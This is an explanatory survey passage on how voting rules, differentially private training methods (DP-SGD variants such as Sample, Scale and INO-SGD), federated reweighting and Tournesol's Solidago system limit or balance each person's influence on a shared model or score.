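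Adaptive clipping can give one group exactly what it wants even when the groups are the same size. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* gives an example in which the clipping norm is always the median gradient length. Suppose five people want x to be 0, five want it to be 10, and it starts at −5. The first group's gradients have length 5 and the second's have length 15. If the method uses the lower of the two middle lengths as the median, it clips everyone to 5. All ten people then pull x upwards equally hard, and the clipping norm shrinks as x approaches 0. When x reaches 0, the clipping norm is also 0, so training stops at the first group's choice instead of the mean, 5. If x starts at 15, training stops at 10, the second group's choice.

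A voting rule can protect minorities without encouraging people to lie, at least when the result is a single number on a fixed scale. *Strategyproof and Proportionally Fair Facility Location* (Aziz, Lam and colleagues, 2021) studies one such rule, the Uniform Phantom mechanism, which adds evenly spaced imaginary votes and takes the median of all the votes. With ten people and a scale from 0 to 10, the imaginary votes are the whole numbers from 1 to 9. In the six-to-four example, the nineteen votes in order are six 0s, the numbers 1 to 9 and four 10s. The median is the tenth vote, 4, which is also the mean of the ten real votes.

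Aziz and colleagues prove that this is the only strategyproof rule that picks the shared value when everyone wants the same one, and the average when every vote is at one end of the scale or the other. Even the ordinary mean leads to the same outcome if people vote strategically and can't vote outside the scale. The six people already vote 0 and the four already vote 10, so nobody can exaggerate further.

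A rule that protects minorities also protects outliers. On a scale from 0 to 100, the rule adds four imaginary votes, at 20, 40, 60 and 80, to those of the first five people. The median of the nine votes is 20, almost as high as the mean of the five real votes, 21.2. Whether this is a good result depends on where the vote at 100 came from, which can't be known from the votes alone. It is a bad result if the vote came from a saboteur or a typing error. If it came from one of five people with an equal claim, the rule gives that person the fifth of the scale they are entitled to, while the ordinary median of 2 gives their vote almost no weight.

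Similar rules exist for dividing a budget between several options. *Discrete Budget Aggregation* (2025) proves that when every voter backs a single option, a truthful rule can give each option its proportional share, rounded up or down to a whole unit. For example, if six people back one project and four back another, a budget of five units splits three to two. No such rule is available for a neural network's parameters, because they don't divide into shares that people can claim.

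### Equal push, equal effect or equal benefit

An equal say in a model could mean that everyone contributes equally large updates during training, that everyone changes the trained model equally, or that everyone benefits equally from it.

Clipping shrinks large gradients but doesn't enlarge small ones, so people can still have unequal influence. A small gradient may mean that a person is happy with the result, like the person who wants 3 when x is 4. Normalising gradients gives each example nearly equal influence, but people who contribute many examples or use several accounts still get more votes.

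Even equal pushes at every step can have unequal effects on a neural network. A push moves the model further where other examples offer little resistance, as it does with the geometric median. Later training may also reinforce one person's change and undo another's. Effects are harder to equalise than pushes because they are much harder to measure.

Equal effect isn't necessarily fair either. When six people want 0 and four want 10, the median is 0 and stays there whichever single person you remove. Each person therefore has the same influence, zero, yet the six get everything they want and the four get nothing. With the mean, removing one of the six moves the result by 0.44, and removing one of the four moves it by 0.67.

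To compare benefits, give each person 10 points minus the distance between the result and their preferred value:

| Rule | Result | Each of the six gets | Each of the four gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0 | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| Mean or Uniform Phantom | 4 | 6 | 4 | 52 |
| Midpoint of the two extremes | 5 | 5 | 5 | 50 |

The median gives the highest total benefit, the midpoint gives everyone the same benefit, and the mean gives each group a benefit in proportion to its size. The midpoint ignores how many people are on each side, so one person who wants 10 could move the result to 5 even if nine others want 0. It also rewards lying, because only the two most extreme votes count.

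A rule that treats everyone's data identically can still benefit people unequally. DP-SGD, for example, reduced accuracy more for smaller groups. Equalising benefits may therefore require giving some people more influence than others, which conflicts with the principle of one unit force per voter.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) analyses voting rules for AI systems by their impact on people instead of by the model's parameters. One of the rules it studies is random dictatorship, which picks a voter at random and does what they want. Nobody gains by lying, and everyone has the same chance of deciding. In the six-to-four example, the result has a 60% chance of being 0 and a 40% chance of being 10, so it averages 4, the same as the mean. But a developer who trains a single model makes only one draw, so either four or six of the ten people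 get nothing.

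## Attempts to set or balance influence person by person

DP-SGD normally gives every example the same sampling rate and clipping norm, but a developer can set both separately for each person. Boenisch and colleagues did this to let people choose their own level of privacy, not to make their influence more equal. A single ε for everyone has to satisfy the most cautious person, so the model learns less than it could from people who would accept a looser limit.

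Researchers call the resulting guarantee individualized privacy. It uses the same inequality as ordinary differential privacy, but ε depends on whose record you add or remove. Boenisch and colleagues assume each person contributes one record.

### Sample and Scale

The Sample method gives people with a higher ε a higher sampling rate, and the Scale method gives them a higher clipping norm. Both choose these values so that everyone reaches their own ε at the last training step.

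For Sample, the developer first chooses the number of steps and the average sampling rate, then solves for the individual rates:

1. Start with the noise multiplier that ordinary DP-SGD would need for the strictest ε.
2. For each group of people with the same ε, find the sampling rate that uses up that ε in exactly the chosen number of steps.
3. Average these rates over everyone in the dataset. The average is too high at first, because the looser groups can have higher rates than the strictest one.
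4. Lower the noise multiplier slightly, which lowers every group's rate, and repeat until the average is right.

Scale takes one calculation. An accountant finds the noise multiplier σ_p that each group p would need if everyone in the dataset had that group's ε. DP-SGD adds noise only once, to the whole sum, so the noise can't differ between people in the same batch. Scale changes their clipping norms instead. If C is the average clipping norm that the developer wants, then

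σ = 1 / (average of 1/σ_p over all people)

C_p = C · σ / σ_p

where σC is the standard deviation of the noise. A group with half the clipping norm of another has twice as much noise relative to its longest possible gradient.

Here are the values for CIFAR-10, with an average sampling rate of 0.020 and an average clipping norm of 0.4:

| ε | Share of people | Sampling rate (Sample) | σ_p (Scale) | Clipping norm (Scale) |
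|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 0.012 | 3.29 | 0.244 |
| 2 | 43% | 0.022 | 1.87 | 0.430 |
| 3 | 23% | 0.031 | 1.40 | 0.574 |

Over 1,465 steps, Sample uses a record from the strictest group about 18 times on average and one from the loosest group about 45 times. It also lowers the noise multiplier from 3.29 to 1.97, so the model learns more.

The next table gives test accuracy in percent for the same mix of privacy levels. Ordinary DP-SGD has to use ε = 1 for everyone.

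| Dataset | DP-SGD | Sample | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.8 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| Photographed house numbers | 83.3 | 85.9 | 85.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.8 | 57.9 | 58.0 |

Some of these gains come from tuning. Boenisch and colleagues chose new learning rates, clipping norms and training lengths for their methods on the last two datasets. With the settings they had tuned for ordinary DP-SGD, both methods reached only 54.9% on CIFAR-10, a gain of about 2 points instead of 5. When they fine-tuned BERT to judge how two sentences relate, with ε values of 5, 7.5 and 10, accuracy rose only from 75.9% to 76.1% with Sample and 76.5% with Scale.

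On the digits, a much cruder method did almost as well. Leaving out the 34% of people with the strictest privacy requirements and training on the rest with ε = 2 gave 97.6% accuracy. This protects the excluded people's privacy perfectly, but it also gives them no influence on the model.

In these tests, Boenisch and colleagues assigned the privacy levels at random, so cautious people had the same kind of data as everyone else. Cautious people can then benefit from what the model learns from others. In a run where 54% of people had ε = 1, the model trained with Sample correctly classified 97.4% of those people's digits, compared with 96.6% when everyone had ε = 1.

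### When cautious people have different data

People may want more privacy because of what their data reveals. Boenisch and colleagues tested an extreme case by changing ε for the cat class of CIFAR-10 and leaving the other classes at 2. With the same number of cat photographs each time, the model recognised 52.9% of cats at ε = 3, 32.6% at ε = 2, and 6.7% at ε = 1.

They also used this effect to make accuracy more equal. With ε = 3 for every handwritten digit, accuracy on the best and worst classes differed by 2.03 percentage points. Adjusting each class's ε by hand cut the gap to 0.39 points with Sample and 0.88 with Scale. The final values ranged from 0.5 for 1s to 6.1 for 9s. In the worst case, an attacker's odds could grow by a factor of about 1.6 for someone who wrote a 1 and about 450 for someone who wrote a 9. Narrowing the accuracy gap this way gave people very different levels of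 privacy, and they no longer chose their own ε.

*INO-SGD* examines cases where people's privacy preferences are linked to their data. In its main example, patients with a stigmatised disease ask for the strongest privacy. The model then learns least from them and may be worst at diagnosing the people it was built to help. This problem can arise even if every group has the same amount of data, whereas disparate impact under a uniform ε usually involves small groups or hard examples.

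Individual limits can differ about tenfold. In one calculation for Sample, an owner with ε = 8 had a sampling rate of 0.19 and an owner with ε = 0.6 had a rate of 0.019. For Scale, ε values of 3 and 0.5 led to clipping norms of 3.29 and 0.33.

The paper gives a condition under which two data owners both benefit from a training step. Let q be an owner's sampling rate, N their number of records and C their clipping norm, and let owner 1 be the stricter one. The condition is

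1 + cos(angle) · (q₂N₂C₂) / (q₁N₁C₁) > τ

The angle is between the two owners' summed gradients, and τ is a positive number that depends on the task. If the condition holds and the learning rate is small enough, the expected loss falls for both owners. If the left side is negative, one owner's loss rises in some tasks.

qNC is the most an owner's data can be expected to push the model in one step. Suppose two hospitals have 10,000 scans each and the same clipping norm, but sampling rates of 0.019 and 0.19. An average batch contains 190 scans from the first and 1,900 from the second, so the second can push ten times as hard. If their gradients are 120 degrees apart, the cosine is −0.5. The second hospital's push against the first is then five times as strong as the first's own push, and the left side is 1 − 5 = −4. With equal sampling rates, the left side would be 0.5.

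Clipping can make this last longer. The ratio stays at ten as long as both hospitals' gradients are longer than their clipping norms, even if the second hospital's gradients are shrinking. In the CIFAR-10 tests, training used up the privacy budget before the stricter owners recovered from the initial drop.

A developer could also use the same product to balance the influence of people who contribute different amounts of data. If one person wrote 100 records and another wrote one, sampling each of the first person's records at a rate of 0.0001 and the second person's record at 0.01 would give both people the same maximum expected push. Boenisch and colleagues didn't need this because they assumed one record per person.

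### Correcting the imbalance without breaking the promise

Sampling an underrepresented group's data more often, the usual remedy, would break the privacy guarantee given to its members. Doubling a person's sampling rate quadruples their privacy loss in the closed-form Rényi formula, and so does doubling their clipping norm without adding noise. Multiplying their loss function by a constant often has no effect, because clipping removes the added gradient length.

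A developer could instead use less data from the people who accepted a looser limit. This stays within everyone's limit but wastes information those people were willing to share.

INO-SGD, the paper's proposed method, gives less weight to the examples in each batch that the model already handles well. These often come from the less strict owners, since the model learns their data faster. However, adding one record can change the weights of others. Suppose a developer always drops the example with the lowest loss. If a strict person's record joins the batch and has the lowest loss, the developer drops it and keeps the record that would otherwise have been dropped. The sum then changes by the other record's clipping norm, which may be much larger than the strict person's.

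To avoid this, INO-SGD sorts the batch from highest to lowest loss and lays the clipping norms end to end along a line. It reduces the weights only in a tail of fixed length at the low-loss end. Each example's weight is the average over its own stretch of the line. In this example, the tail has length 2 and a weight of 0, and record S joins a batch of three:

| Record, from highest loss to lowest | Clipping norm | Weight without S | Weight with S |
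|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| S | 1 | – | 0 |

S takes up half of the tail and pushes half of R out. R can now contribute up to 1 to the sum instead of 0, so adding S changes the sum by at most 1, which is S's own clipping norm. The paper proves that this works for any tail whose weights never rise towards the low-loss end, and recommends using weights that fall gradually in practice. Sorting by loss needs no extra privacy budget, because the losses come from the current noisy model and the limit on each record's effect still holds.

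The table compares overall accuracy, in percent, in two tests. In the first, one owner has pictures of fish and ε = 1, and another has pictures of vehicles and ε = 5. In the second, ten owners hold one CIFAR-10 class each, with ε from 6 to 15. The middle columns show the accuracy when the developer randomly discards data from the less strict owners.

| Test | No correction | Discard 10% | Discard 50% | INO-SGD |
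|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish and vehicles | 46.4 | 43.9 | 40.7 | 48.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.4 | 62.5 | 56.5 | 66.7 |

INO-SGD raised accuracy for the stricter owners by about 10 percentage points in the main tests. In tests with ten and a hundred owners, it helped the strictest owners most, but the least strict lost some accuracy. It also helped stricter owners in tests on medical data, including chest X-rays in which pneumonia patients had ε = 0.5 and healthy people had ε = 5. Gaps in accuracy remained. A longer tail narrows them further, but past a certain length it lowers accuracy for everyone.

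Giving priority to examples with a high loss can favour mislabelled or planted records, because the model tends to get those wrong. INO-SGD still did better than uncorrected training when the researchers changed 10% of the labels at random, but coordinated poisoning would be a harder test. A hospital's chosen ε also applies to each scan separately, not to all its scans together.

### Reweighting clients in federated learning

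Researchers in federated learning have tried to make a shared model work equally well for all clients, the devices or institutions that train on their own data. *Mitigating Unfairness in Differentially-Private Federated Learning* (Du, Xiang and Wu, 2025) cites an earlier experiment with tweets from 1,101 accounts. The shared model's accuracy was below 25% for hundreds of accounts and above 75% for others.

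A method called q-FedAvg addresses this by giving more weight to clients for whom the model does badly. In effect, it multiplies a client's gradient by

(loss)^α

where α sets how strongly it favours them. Clipping can cancel this. Suppose two clients have gradients of length 2 and losses of 2 and 0.5. With α = 1, reweighting changes the lengths to 4 and 1. A clipping norm of 1 then makes them equal again. The developer could apply the weights after clipping, but one client could then change the sum by more and the noise would have to increase.

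Du and colleagues compared ordinary federated training and q-FedAvg, each with and without differential privacy. Adding uniform clipping and noise made performance less equal across clients, even with q-FedAvg. They conclude that the privacy step undermines reweighting done before it, though it may not cancel all of the benefit.

Their own method chooses clipping norms during training to reduce both the overall loss and the differences between clients. They report that it lowered the variance of performance across clients by about 20–30% compared with a leading private method, with almost the same accuracy. This is a modest change, since a 30% drop in variance lowers the standard deviation by only about 16%.

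### Tournesol and Solidago

Tournesol, a website in everyday use where people jointly score YouTube videos, limits each contributor's effect on the shared scores, but it doesn't train a large language model. VaultGemma's training capped the influence of each text sequence on a language model, not the influence of each person.

Tournesol's users compare two videos at a time and indicate, on a scale from −10 to 10, which one they would recommend more widely. Hoang and colleagues describe Solidago, the system that turns these comparisons into scores. It first decides how much to trust each account. Users get full trust, a score of 1, if they confirm an email address from a domain that doesn't let people open many accounts easily, such as the World Health Organization's. They can also vouch for others. Someone with full trust who vouches for n people passes each of them

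0.8 / (5 + n)

That is 0.13 for one person, or 0.08 each for five people. Fake accounts can vouch for one another, but Hoang and colleagues proved that one user's vouches add at most four times that user's own trust to the system.

Solidago then sets voting rights separately for each video. Users without trust get a small vote, and these extra votes can total at most 2 plus a tenth of the trusted votes. If ten fully trusted people and 100 people without trust rate a video publicly, the extra votes can total 3, so each person without trust gets 0.03 of a vote. Adding another thousand accounts without trust would leave the total at 3. The drawback is that an honest newcomer also gets only 0.03 of a vote. Ratings that a user keeps private count half as much as public ones, because outsiders can't check them.

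Next, Solidago calculates personal scores from each user's comparisons and puts them on a common scale. It uses the 100 most active users with enough trust as the reference for this scale, so heavy contributors have some extra influence here. It then combines the scores with a rule based on Lipschitz resilience. At this step, one full vote can move a video's displayed score by at most about 10 points on a scale from −100 to 100. If only untrusted accounts have rated a video, they share at most two votes, however many accounts there are, so they can move its score by at most about 20 points from zero.

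Solidago's rule is meant to give roughly the 20th percentile of users' scores instead of the median, so a video that half of users love and half hate scores lower than one that nearly everyone likes. This gives critics more weight than supporters. Solidago therefore limits influence but isn't designed to make it equal, and it doesn't provide differential privacy for the displayed scores.

Hoang and colleagues tested Solidago with simulated users, some of whom rated videos the opposite way from the general view. Stricter limits on each user's influence made the scores more resistant to these users, while looser limits gave more accurate scores when most users were trustworthy. The simulation assumed that everyone with a confirmed email address was honest, but a real attacker could take over such an account.

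Tournesol has used Solidago since September 2023. A year later, more than 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons covering more than 35,000 videos. Hoang and colleagues hadn't surveyed users, but report that several active ones thought the new system interpreted their ratings much better.
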